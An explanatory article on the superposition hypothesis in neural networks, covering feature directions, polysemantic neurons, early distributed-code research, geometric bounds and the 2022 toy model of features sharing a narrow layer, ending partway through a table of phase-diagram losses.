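# The superposition hypothesis: how narrow layers lead neural networks to share neurons among features

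## Neurons, features and directions

The superposition hypothesis proposes that an artificial neural network can represent more properties of its input than a layer has neurons, because the properties share neurons and only a few of them are present at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the idea its best-known form in *Toy Models of Superposition* and demonstrated the effect in small networks. The hypothesis matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. Researchers in that field would like to interpret a network one neuron at a time, but they often find neurons with no single meaning, such as one in an image classifier that responds to both cats and cars. Superposition is the leading explanation for such neurons, but there are others, and comparing them requires some definitions.

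### Layers and neurons

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer represents the input, such as a photograph or a sentence, as a list of m numbers called activations. A neuron is one position in that list, and m is the layer's width. To compute a neuron's value, the network multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias), and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. In this literature that function is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, and nobody assigns a meaning to a neuron beforehand.

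The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron, all at right angles to each other. For a layer of two neurons, this space is a plane, with one neuron's value along the horizontal axis and the other's along the vertical. For a layer of a thousand neurons, it has a thousand dimensions.

### What counts as a feature

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French" or "the picture contains a dog". Its value is zero when the property is absent and usually positive when it is present. Most properties are absent from most inputs. This is called sparsity. If p is the probability that a feature is active on a given input, a feature with p = 0.01 is active on one input in a hundred, on average.

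Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, which would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", and counting only properties that people understand, which would exclude anything a network discovers before its users do. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead use the word for a geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls these the "content" and "vehicle" senses of the word. It is useful to keep them separate, and "feature" can refer to the property and "feature direction"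 to its representation in the layer. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts the unclear nature of features among the field's most significant open questions.

### Feature directions and overlap

A feature direction is the list of m numbers that a feature adds to the layer when it is active at strength 1. Suppose that in a layer of two neurons the direction for "French" is (0.6, 0.8). A French text at strength 1 then adds 0.6 to one neuron and 0.8 to the other, and at strength 3 it adds 1.8 and 2.4. When several features are active their contributions simply add up. With n features, values f₁ to fₙ and directions w₁ to wₙ, the layer's activations are

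h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ.

This additive picture is an assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis. It requires only the step from feature values to activations to be linear. Earlier layers may need a lot of nonlinear computation to work out whether a text is in French. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version, which covers only some concepts. They cite substantial evidence against the strong version. Claims about superposition need only the weak version to hold for the features in question.

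The dot product measures how much two directions overlap. It multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. For directions of length 1, the dot product is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles), and −1 when they point opposite ways. The same operation reads a feature off the layer by projecting the activations onto the feature's direction. With activations of (1.8, 2.4), the projection onto "French" is 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 3, which is the feature's original strength. A neuron in the next layer can do this in a single step because it already computes a weighted sum. Elhage and colleagues give this as one reason to expect linear representations.

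Now add a feature, "legal text", with direction (1, 0). Its dot product with "French" is 0.6. An English contract, with "legal text" at strength 1 and "French" at 0, still gives a reading of 0.6 for French. This error is interference. For directions of length 1, the reading for feature i is

fᵢ + the sum, over every other feature j, of (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ,

so an overlapping feature does damage only on inputs where it is active. That is why sparsity matters so much to the hypothesis.

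Interference in a projection does not always mean that the information is lost. In the French example, dividing the second neuron's value by 0.8 instead of projecting recovers "French" perfectly, because "legal text" does not affect that neuron. A suitable readout can always separate two directions in a plane unless they lie on the same line. Interference becomes a serious problem when there are more directions than dimensions.

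### Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Barez and colleagues also require that altering a polysemantic neuron's activation change the network's behaviour in connection with each of the concepts. A feature has a distributed code when it is spread over several neurons, as "French" is with its 0.6 and 0.8. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, points out that people also use "distributed" more loosely for composition, where a layer represents a green square with one neuron for green and another for square, each with a clear meaning.

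In many layers, features may line up with individual neurons because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and so treats the neuron axes differently from every other direction. Such a layer has a privileged basis. Other parts of a network, such as the residual stream of a transformer (the architecture behind current language models), lack one. The residual stream is a running list of numbers that the transformer's components read from and add to through weights. If its axes were rotated in any way, those weights could be adjusted so that the network computed the same outputs.

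Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a language model with 200 million parameters. After removing a small dependence on the axes from one normalisation step, they could rotate the residual stream at random with almost no change in the model's error. But in a typical layer of the trained model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales its updates one weight at a time. Training may therefore favour some axes to some extent even when the architecture favours none. The link looks more direct where there is an activation function. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that activation functions themselves create privileged bases and that representations tend to align with them.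 A privileged basis makes alignment more likely but does not guarantee it.

### A definition in two conditions

Superposition concerns the directions, whatever the individual neurons look like. The most careful definition comes from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, adopt it. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

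1. Interference: the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
2. Recoverability: a single decoder, meaning a rule that turns the layer's activations back into feature values, recovers every feature in the set to a stated accuracy.

Accuracy is measured by R², which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the feature's variance. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's average value. The definition requires an R² of at least 1 − ε for each feature, where ε is a chosen tolerance. Because the error is averaged over inputs, a code can meet this requirement and still have large errors on rare inputs.

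Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, two features in a layer of width one. Each feature is either 0 or 1, independently, with probability p of being 1. The first has direction +1 and the second −1, so the single neuron holds f₁ − f₂. Two ReLUs decode a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second. The result is correct unless both features are active, in which case they cancel to zero and are wrongly decoded as absent. This happens with probability p², and R² is 1 − p/(1 − p). For p = 0.01, R² is about 0.99, so one neuron can represent both features well.

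How well the features can be recovered depends on the decoder, though. The best linear decoder, which can only multiply the neuron's value by one constant and add another, reaches an R² of exactly 0.5 in this example, no matter how sparse the features are. Prieto and colleagues therefore call a feature's superposition linear if a linear decoder is good enough and non-linear if only some other decoder is. Researchers often look for a feature by fitting a linear readout to a layer, but a mediocre score on that test does not show that the feature is missing.

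This tiny layer could instead have used its one neuron for the first feature and dropped the second. If the decoder always reports the dropped feature as absent, the expected squared error is p, compared with 2p² for the shared code. At p = 0.01, sharing has a much lower error, 0.0002 against 0.01, but above p = 0.5 dropping the feature is better. The layer is equally narrow in both cases, so its narrowness does not determine which option is better.

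Other authors define superposition differently, which matters when comparing results. Elhage and colleagues reserve the term for representations with more features than dimensions. The two conditions alone are looser, since "French" and "legal text" satisfy them with two features in two dimensions. Shi and colleagues isolate the case that the hypothesis is about by checking whether the number of recoverable features per dimension exceeds 1. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, call any two features with a nonzero dot product superposed, with no recovery condition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) keeps a recovery condition, but it covers only which features are active, not their values.

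### Turning the axes by 45 degrees

An example from the survey by Shi and colleagues shows why defining features in terms of neurons would not work. Two unrelated features lie on the two axes of a plane, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each neuron responds to one feature, so both neurons are monosemantic. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the directions to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Either feature alone now changes the activation of both neurons, so both neurons are polysemantic and each feature has a distributed code.

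The new directions still don't overlap, since their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. If both features are active at strength 1, the neurons hold 0 and 1.41, and projecting onto each direction gives back exactly 1 and 1. The rotated code fails the interference condition, so it is not in superposition, even though its neurons mix the features. Olah calls this a trivial kind of distributed representation, since the geometry is the same as before. Chaudhari and colleagues make the same observation about orthogonal features that aren't aligned with the neuron axes, but for brevity the rest of their paper uses "more monosemantic" to mean "less superposed".

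The rotation is harmless only while no ReLU acts on the neurons. A ReLU would turn the second feature's activations of (−0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0.71), and projection would then give both features a strength of 0.5. This is why a privileged basis encourages features to align with the axes. In a space without one, nothing encourages that alignment, so we should expect a single coordinate to respond to several features. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues typically reserve the word "neuron" for privileged axes.

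A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so if five features each have a direction in the same plane, some of them must overlap. If the directions are evenly spaced, like five spokes of a wheel at 72 degrees, each has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. When one feature is active alone at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from each and applying a ReLU sets every reading to zero except the correct feature's, which shrinks to 0.69. But if the features on spokes one and three are both active at strength 1, the activations are identical to those that the feature on spoke two would produce alone at strength 0.62. If feature strengths can vary, no decoder can tell these inputs apart. The code works to the extent that such coincidences are rare. The layer could instead avoid overlap by giving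 two of the features an axis each, but the other three would then have no direction and be lost.

The five-spoke code and the rotated code look much the same at the level of a single neuron, since both produce neurons that respond to unrelated things. When features outnumber neurons and every feature has a direction, at least one neuron must respond to two features. But finding such polysemantic neurons does not prove superposition, because a rotation can also produce them, as can accidents of training in a layer with more neurons than it needs. Barez and colleagues make this point specifically about large language models, where they regard superposition as a hypothesis still to be established. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained network. Doing so would require knowing the feature directions, which researchers have to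 estimate with tools such as sparse autoencoders, wide auxiliary networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a few active components.

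## How the hypothesis arose, from distributed codes to the cat-and-car neuron

Researchers argued over whether concepts share neurons in the brain long before they asked the same about image classifiers. *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (Feldman, 1986) described the traditional proposals as two extremes, in which either each concept has its own neuron or every concept uses the whole population. People building artificial networks faced the same choice in their designs, and they worked out much of the reasoning behind superposition as they made it.

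### Shared units in the 1980s

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in a chapter also called *Distributed Representations*, argued for sharing units (their word for artificial neurons) among entities. In a local code, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed code, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. They argued mainly that distributed codes are more efficient. An on-off unit conveys a full bit of information only if it is on half the time, and a unit reserved for one rare thing is almost always off, so it conveys much less.

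They illustrated this with the position of a dot. If the space is divided into small, separate zones with one unit each, accuracy grows only with the kth root of the number of units, where k is the number of dimensions. They proposed large, overlapping zones instead. A dot then switches on every unit whose zone contains it, and the combination locates the dot more precisely than any single unit could. With N units and zones of radius r, accuracy is proportional to N × r^(k−1), so doubling the radius in a six-dimensional space makes the code 32 times as accurate without adding units. They called this coarse coding and noted that it works only when the features present at any moment are sparse. If several dots fall in the same zone, the pattern of active units no longer shows which dots are there.

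A second example comes closer to superposition. Hinton and his co-authors described a network that maps a word's spelling to the components of its meaning through a middle layer. Each middle unit switches on for any of w different words and supports every meaning component of all of them. Each word switches on u middle units, and a meaning component fires only if all u support it. The right components therefore always fire. A wrong one fires only if every active unit happens to support it because of some other word, which has probability

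(1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u,

where p is the fraction of words whose meaning includes that component. There are w/u times as many words as middle units. With u = 100, w = 200 and p = 0.01, the layer serves twice as many words as it has units, and a wrong component fires about 5 times in 10 million. At four words per unit the error rises to 16%. If instead p is 0.1, a wrong component is practically certain to fire even at two words per unit.

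By 1986 there was a worked example of a network representing more items than it had units. Its errors stay small because the features are sparse and a threshold removes partial support. The example doesn't cover the later hypothesis fully, because the network handles one word at a time and never has to separate several that are present together. The calculation also concerns a designed network, whereas the trained one had 20 middle units for 20 words and so didn't need to compress them.

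### Sparse coding

In the 1990s, neuroscientists took up the related problem of how to find the features. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, modelled a patch of a natural image as a weighted sum of basic patterns. They used an algorithm to learn the patterns, with a penalty that kept most of the weights near zero. The learned patterns were localised, oriented and tuned to a particular scale, much like the responses of simple cells in the primary visual cortex. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they examined codes with more patterns than the input has effective dimensions. The patterns in such a code have to overlap, and sparsity helps narrow down the many possible sums for each image.

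Sparse coding of images is the reverse of superposition. The code has more units than the image has pixels, so each pattern can have its own unit and no unit needs to be polysemantic. But the same mathematics applies if we treat a network's layer as the image and its unknown features as the patterns. Sparse autoencoders are based on this analogy.

### Word vectors as sums of senses

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, applied sparse coding to a learned language representation. A word embedding gives each word a vector, typically of a few hundred numbers, that an algorithm fits to the company the word keeps in a large body of text. A word such as "tie" gets only one vector, although it can mean a garment, a drawn match or a physical act. Arora and colleagues argued that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of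 the vectors that the separate senses would have had:

v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃) + …

They proved a version of this under a simple model of how text arises. The model draws a topic vector c at random for each short window of text, and a word w appears with probability proportional to exp(c · v(w)), so words whose vectors point in the topic's direction are more likely. A word's vector is then approximately a fixed linear transformation of the average vector of the words around it. If a word has two senses, which occur f₁ and f₂ times, averaging over all its occurrences mixes the two kinds of context in proportion to their frequency, so the coefficients of the two sense vectors are f₁/(f₁ + f₂) and f₂/(f₁ + f₂).

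To test this on real text, they merged random pairs of unrelated words into artificial words with two known senses and retrained the embedding. With ten merged pairs, the predicted and learned vectors had an average cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both to length 1) of 0.91 for GloVe, a standard embedding method. With 30,000 pairs, covering about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still 0.77. They also built sense vectors from dictionary definitions and example sentences. The vectors of real ambiguous words lay fairly close to the space spanned by their sense vectors, with a cosine of 0.72 to 0.76.

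Recovering a word's senses without knowing them in advance is harder, because a vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to find about 2,000 shared directions, which they called atoms of discourse, in a 300-dimensional embedding, and allowed each word to use at most five. For "tie", the words nearest to the five atoms were about clothing, league seasons, goalless matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera atom is a mistake, and they report that the last one or two atoms often are. They also tested whether the method could choose a word's true senses from 20 candidates. When it returned four senses per word, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses, roughly as well as non-native English speakers did.

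These results show a learned representation with several times more apparently meaningful directions than dimensions. They are weaker evidence that a shortage of dimensions causes the sharing. The proof derives the sum from averaging over contexts and does not require the senses to outnumber the dimensions, so a very wide embedding would also add senses together. The figure of 2,000 depends on the method too, which returns as many atoms as the user requests. Arora and colleagues chose it because repeated runs from different starting points found largely the same atoms. The vector for "tie" also always contains the word's senses, whichever one a sentence uses, whereas the features present in a network's layer change with the input.

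### Cats, cars and InceptionV1

Meanwhile, researchers kept finding neurons in image classifiers that were hard to interpret, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the modern discussion to these observations. According to that paper, Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons, and several later groups described neurons that fired for unrelated concepts. In 2020, Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

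In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the neurons and weights of InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs. They thought most of the neurons they studied were understandable, including detectors for curves and dog heads. But one neuron, 4e:55, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. An earlier article, *Feature Visualization*, had discussed this neuron.

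The team used feature visualisation to check whether neuron 4e:55 detects some subtle visual property that cats and cars share, such as a rounded outline with two bright spots. In this method, an algorithm adjusts an image step by step to make a chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible, so everything in the final image is there because it raised the neuron's activation. The images for 4e:55 showed cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no common shape. This is decent evidence that several distinct things can drive the neuron. It doesn't measure how often each does so in ordinary photographs, or how much the later layers rely on each, and researchers re-examined the neuron in 2026. The team had run many more tests on its curve detectors, including tests with synthetic images and a version of the circuit with weights set by hand.

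Olah and colleagues introduced the word "superposition" for a separate finding in the same network. One of its middle layers has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. They expected another car detector in the next layer, but the weights spread the car signal over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because the network already had a clean car neuron before mixing its signal with others, they concluded that the mixing was not simply a failure to tell cars from dogs. They suggested that it saves neurons because, if cars and dogs seldom appear together, a later layer can determine which of the two is present without either having neurons of its own. They offered the same explanation for polysemantic neurons in general.

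The observation fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. The paper did not report whether a wider network would keep cars and dogs apart, which would be the natural way to test whether a scarcity of neurons was the cause. The explanation also depends on the two features seldom being active together, which isn't quite the same as each being rare, and many photographs contain both a dog and a car.

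### The argument in four premises

By the time Elhage and colleagues set out the hypothesis in 2022, the argument had four parts:

1. The features that would be useful to a network outnumber the neurons in its layers.
2. Most of these features are rarely active.
3. A space of m dimensions has room for many more than m nearly orthogonal directions.
4. A nonlinearity can filter out the small errors that arise because the directions are only nearly orthogonal.

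If all four hold, a layer can carry more features than it has neurons and still let later layers read them.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical, and in 2022 neither was based on a direct count. Arora and colleagues note that English has far more word senses than their 2,000 atoms, let alone their 300 dimensions, which makes premise 1 plausible for word vectors. For premise 2, they estimate that the topic at a typical point in a text combines only three or four of the 2,000 atoms, or about 0.2%. But their method looks for sparse sums, so it is not a neutral test of premise 2. Any count of features also depends on the definition of a feature, which remains unsettled.

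Premise 3 is mathematical, and premise 4 is partly so. One can prove that a given filter removes errors of a given size, but whether trained networks contain such filters is an empirical question.

### How much room there is

The usual support for premise 3 is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. It says that any N points can be mapped into a space of far fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them, and that the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of N. If the points are N perpendicular vectors of length 1, they stay nearly perpendicular after the mapping. So for a fixed tolerance, the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a layer grows exponentially with its width.

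The exponential growth is slow at first. If we choose directions at random in a layer of width m, a standard probability bound guarantees room for about exp(mε²/4) of them with every overlap below ε. For ε = 0.1 and a width of 10,000, that is about 70 billion directions. For a width of 1,000 it is 12, far fewer than the layer's 1,000 perpendicular axes. Cleverer arrangements fit more directions than this bound guarantees, but saying that a layer has room for "exponentially many" is not very informative without giving its width and the overlap allowed.

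The lemma also does not settle whether a layer's contents can be read back. Shi and colleagues point out that it covers only pairs of directions, whereas a layer holds sums of directions, and different sums can coincide, as they did in the five-spoke code.

The Welch bound describes the limit from the other side. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with n greater than m, at least one pair must have a dot product of size

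√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

or more. With 1,000 directions in 100 dimensions this is √(900/99,900), or about 0.095. A related bound covers all the overlaps together: if we square the dot product of every direction with every other and add up the results, the total is at least n(n − m)/m. In the example that is 9,000, or an average of 9 per feature.

The proof of the second bound uses the n-by-n table of all the dot products, which has 1s on the diagonal because each direction has length 1. The table's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions) add up to the sum of the diagonal, n. At most m of them are nonzero, because the directions span only m dimensions. The squares of all the entries have the same sum as the squares of the eigenvalues. That sum is smallest when m eigenvalues each equal n/m, which gives m × (n/m)² = n²/m. The squares of the diagonal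 entries add up to n, so the squares of the other entries add up to at least n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m.

### From overlap to error

These totals matter because interference adds up over the active features. In the best possible arrangement of 1,000 directions in 100 dimensions, each feature's squared overlaps with all the others sum to exactly 9. If active features have strength +1 or −1 at random and independently, their contributions to the error are uncorrelated, so the average squared errors add.

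If all 1,000 features are active, the average squared error in each reading is 9, so the typical error is 3, while the signal is only 1. If we approximate the error with a bell curve, even the sign of a feature comes out right only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, about 10 are active at once. The average squared error falls to 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, and the typical error to 0.3. An active feature is now well above most of the noise. As a rule of thumb, when the features greatly outnumber the dimensions, the typical error is about √(k/m), where k is the average number of active features. This error doesn't depend on the total number of features, so a layer can hold very many of them as long as few are active together.

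But sparsity is not enough without premise 4. With 1% of features active, the error of 0.09 affects all 1,000 readings, including those of the 990 or so absent features, so the total squared error is 90. A decoder that treated every feature as absent would have a total of only 10. Shi and colleagues give the lowest total that any linear readout can achieve when features are uncorrelated and equally variable, which here is 9. A layer that gives 100 features an axis each and drops the other 900 has the same error. So with a linear readout, sharing has no advantage over dropping in this setting, no matter how sparse the features are.

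Suppose a nonlinear filter makes the decoder output +1 or −1 for a feature only if its reading exceeds 0.9 in absolute value, and 0 otherwise. By the same bell-curve estimate, the decoder falsely detects about 3 of the 990 absent features and misses about 4 of the 10 active ones, for a total squared error of between 6 and 7, somewhat below 9. If only 0.1% of features are active, the typical error is below 0.1, and a threshold of 0.5 produces almost no mistakes. Two ReLUs with negative biases, one for each sign, can do a rougher version of this filtering, but they also shrink the true signal, as in the five-spoke example.

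So 1% is acceptable for a network that can tolerate some errors, but a comfortable margin requires greater sparsity or width. Mathematicians had studied a stricter form of the problem, called compressed sensing, which aims to recover a sparse list of numbers exactly from fewer measurements than the list has entries. This is often possible, though the number of measurements needed, which corresponds to the network's width, depends on the decoder.

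Even if all four premises are true, the argument shows only that a good shared code can exist, not that training finds one. A network can always keep its 100 most useful features and drop the rest. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that earlier work had hypothesised superposition, but that they knew of no unambiguous demonstration of it in a neural network.

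## The 2022 toy model: many features through a narrow layer

In a trained language model, nobody knows the features in advance, so it is hard to show that they outnumber the neurons. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by making up the features. They generated lists of n numbers, treated each number as the value of one feature, and trained a small network to pass each list through a layer of width m, smaller than n, and then rebuild it. They could then see from the trained weights which features the layer had kept and in what directions.

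### Building the model

Each input x is a list of n feature values. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. When a feature is active, its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a choice Elhage and colleagues call arbitrary. They write S for the probability that a feature is inactive, so p = 1 − S. They think of the list as the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron.

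The network has two steps:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The network therefore computes output i by projecting h onto feature i's direction, adding a bias bᵢ, and replacing a negative result with zero. With 20 features and a width of 5, training adjusts 100 weights and 20 biases.

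Using W for both steps makes clear which direction belongs to which feature. It would also give the ideal decoder if the directions had length 1 and were all at right angles. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, an explanatory post, notes that this argument would fail if the middle layer had a ReLU, which helps explain why it has none. Without one, the middle layer has no privileged basis, so we can use this version of the model to study only shared dimensions, not the meanings of individual neurons.

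The network can set the bias for a dropped feature to the feature's average value, p/2, which is a better guess than zero. It can also use a negative bias to remove small amounts of interference from a feature that the layer has kept.

Training minimises the squared error, weighted by importance:

L = the sum, over all inputs and all features i, of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

The main experiments used 20 features with a width of 5 and Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ, and 80 features with a width of 20 and Iᵢ = 0.9ⁱ. In the smaller model, an error on the last feature counts about a thousandth as much as the same error on the first. Elhage and colleagues varied p from 1, where every feature is always active, down to 0.001. An interactive re-creation, *Toy Model of Superposition*, offers seven values of p: 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.03, 0.01, 0.003 and 0.001. It trains the model using AdamW (a variant of Adam) with a weight decay of 0.0001.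 Elhage and colleagues found a width of 2 much harder to train than a width of 3, and for clean results they had to fit each model several times and keep the fit with the lowest loss.

### Reading the weights

The middle layer has no preferred axes, so rotating all the feature directions together changes W but not the outputs. Elhage and colleagues therefore plotted WᵀW, the n-by-n table of dot products between feature directions, which rotation doesn't change. The entry in row i and column j is the amount that feature j, at strength 1, adds to output i before the bias and the ReLU.

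Suppose a layer of width 2 gives four features the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0, −1) and D = (0, 0). Then WᵀW is:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This table shows all three outcomes that Elhage and colleagues distinguish. A has a dedicated dimension, so its row has a 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. B and C share a dimension, and the −1 entries are the interference between them. The layer has dropped D, which has no direction, so D's output is just the bias.

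For larger models, "Toy Models of Superposition" condenses the table into one coloured bar per feature. The bar's length is the length of the feature's direction, which is about 1 for a feature the layer represents and about 0 for one it has dropped. The colour shows how much the other features overlap with it. To calculate the overlap, the paper projects each of their directions onto this one, squares the results and adds them up. In the example, the overlap is 0 for A and 1 for B and C. When the overlap is 1 or more, some group of other features can activate the direction as strongly as the feature itself does.

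### With and without the ReLU

Elhage and colleagues first trained a linear version, with no ReLU on the output. With 20 features and a width of 5, it gives the five most important features a dimension each and drops the other 15. Principal component analysis, the standard linear compression method, does much the same, keeping the m directions along which the data vary most. If training goes well, the linear solution is the same at every level of sparsity.

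We can see why from the loss. For independent features with equal variance, once the bias has taken care of the averages, the expected loss of the linear model is proportional to

the sum over i of Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)², plus the sum over all pairs i ≠ j of Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of feature i's direction. The first sum falls as the layer represents more features, and Elhage and colleagues call this the feature benefit. The second sum is interference. Sparsity only affects the variance, which multiplies the whole expression, so it cannot change which weights are best.

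For two equally important features in one dimension, with weights a and b, the loss simplifies to 1 + (1 − a² − b²)². Its minimum is 1, which is also the loss from keeping one feature and dropping the other, so sharing the dimension can do no better than that. If one feature is more important, the best linear solution keeps that one and drops the other.

With the ReLU, the network behaves like the linear version when p = 1. As p falls, it represents more than five features by letting their directions overlap. The less important features start sharing dimensions first, while the most important ones still have their own. At the lowest values of p, every feature shares dimensions with others. The larger model, with 80 features and a width of 20, follows the same pattern.

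The clearest illustration uses five features of decreasing importance and a width of 2:

- At p = 1, the two most important features are at right angles, and the layer drops the other three.
- At p = 0.2, the four most important features form two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. The layer drops the fifth.
- At p = 0.1, all five features have directions, arranged as a pentagon.

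The 2022 model uses the same weights to encode and decode, but *The Persian Rug* (2024) uses separate weights and finds a similar contrast between linear and ReLU models. When all the features are alike and independent, the linear model's loss falls at a constant rate as the layer widens, while the ReLU model's loss falls much faster.

### Why the ReLU makes such a difference

When features are very sparse, most of the loss comes from inputs with a single active feature. With 20 features and p = 0.001, about 98% of inputs have no active feature, 2% have one, and only 0.02% have more. If feature i alone is active, at strength 1, the loss on that input is

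Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))², plus the sum over every other feature j of Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)².

In the linear model, an overlap of −1 adds as much error as an overlap of +1. Here the ReLU turns a negative overlap into zero, so two opposite directions don't interfere as long as only one of the features is active, which is why opposite pairs appear first. A negative bias lets the ReLU remove slightly positive overlaps too, as in the five-spoke code. The bias also weakens the active feature's signal, and the trained networks compensate by making that feature's direction a little longer.

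None of this helps much when features are dense. At p = 0.1, about 61% of inputs to the 20-feature model have two or more active features. Interference on those inputs can reduce an active feature's reading, and the ReLU cannot restore it.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which has one neuron and two on-off features, each active independently with probability p. If the features share the neuron, with directions +1 and −1, the expected error is 2p², because sharing fails only when both are active. Keeping one feature and always outputting zero for the other gives an expected error of p. At p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it.

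A short calculation shows why the best linear decoder is limited to an R² of 0.5 here. Each feature has variance v = p(1 − p). The layer's value f₁ − f₂ has variance 2v, and its covariance with f₁ is v. The fraction of f₁'s variance that a linear prediction can explain is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

v² / (v × 2v) = 1/2.

The same is true of f₂, so the total error is v. Storing one feature perfectly and predicting the average of the other gives the same total error.

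This also shows that always outputting a dropped feature's average, p, is better than outputting zero, as Shi and colleagues point out. It reduces the loss from p to p(1 − p), or from 0.05 to 0.0475 in the example. Sharing, which has a loss of 2p², is now better than dropping only when p is below 1/3, rather than 1/2.

But it is only fair to improve the shared code as well. When the layer holds zero, there is a small chance that both features are active, namely

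q = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²),

and the best output for each feature is then q. The toy model can produce exactly this by setting both biases to q and shortening both directions to a squared length of 1 − q. With that change, sharing beats dropping for every p below 1/2. At p = 0.05 these refinements make little difference. Sharing costs about a tenth as much as dropping with or without them.

### The phase diagrams

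To see how importance affects the choice, Elhage and colleagues drew phase diagrams, named after the charts physicists use to show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas. The first covers two features in one dimension. One feature has an importance of 1. The importance of the other, the "extra" feature, runs from 0.1 to 10 along one axis, and p runs from 1 to 0.01 along the other. At each point they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The colour shows whether the layer dropped the extra feature, represented it in the same dimension as the other feature, or used the whole dimension for it.

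The borders are easy to work out for features that are 0 or 1, if a dropped feature is always read as zero. If the extra feature has importance I, the loss is (1 + I)p² for sharing, Ip for dropping the extra feature, and p for dropping the first feature. When the two features are equally important, sharing has the lowest loss if p is below 0.5. When one is ten times as important as the other, p has to be below about 0.09, because sharing also causes errors in the more important feature and is only worthwhile if those errors are rare.

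Elhage and colleagues also calculated a theoretical diagram by comparing the loss of the natural candidate solutions. The trained models showed the same kind of sharp borders as this diagram. At a border, the loss curves of two solutions cross, so the best solution changes abruptly. The researchers call this a phase change, using the term loosely to mean a discontinuous change.

A second diagram adds a third feature and a second dimension. The table gives the expected total error at p = 0.2 when two features have importance 1 and the third has importance I. The features are again 0 or 1.

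| Arrangement | I = 0.1 | I = 0.4 | I = 1 | I = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the extra feature | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Drop one of the others | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Pair the extra feature with one of the others | 0.044 | 0.056 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| Pair the two others, and give the extra feature its own dimension | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Space all three at 120 degrees | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.072 | 0.096 |

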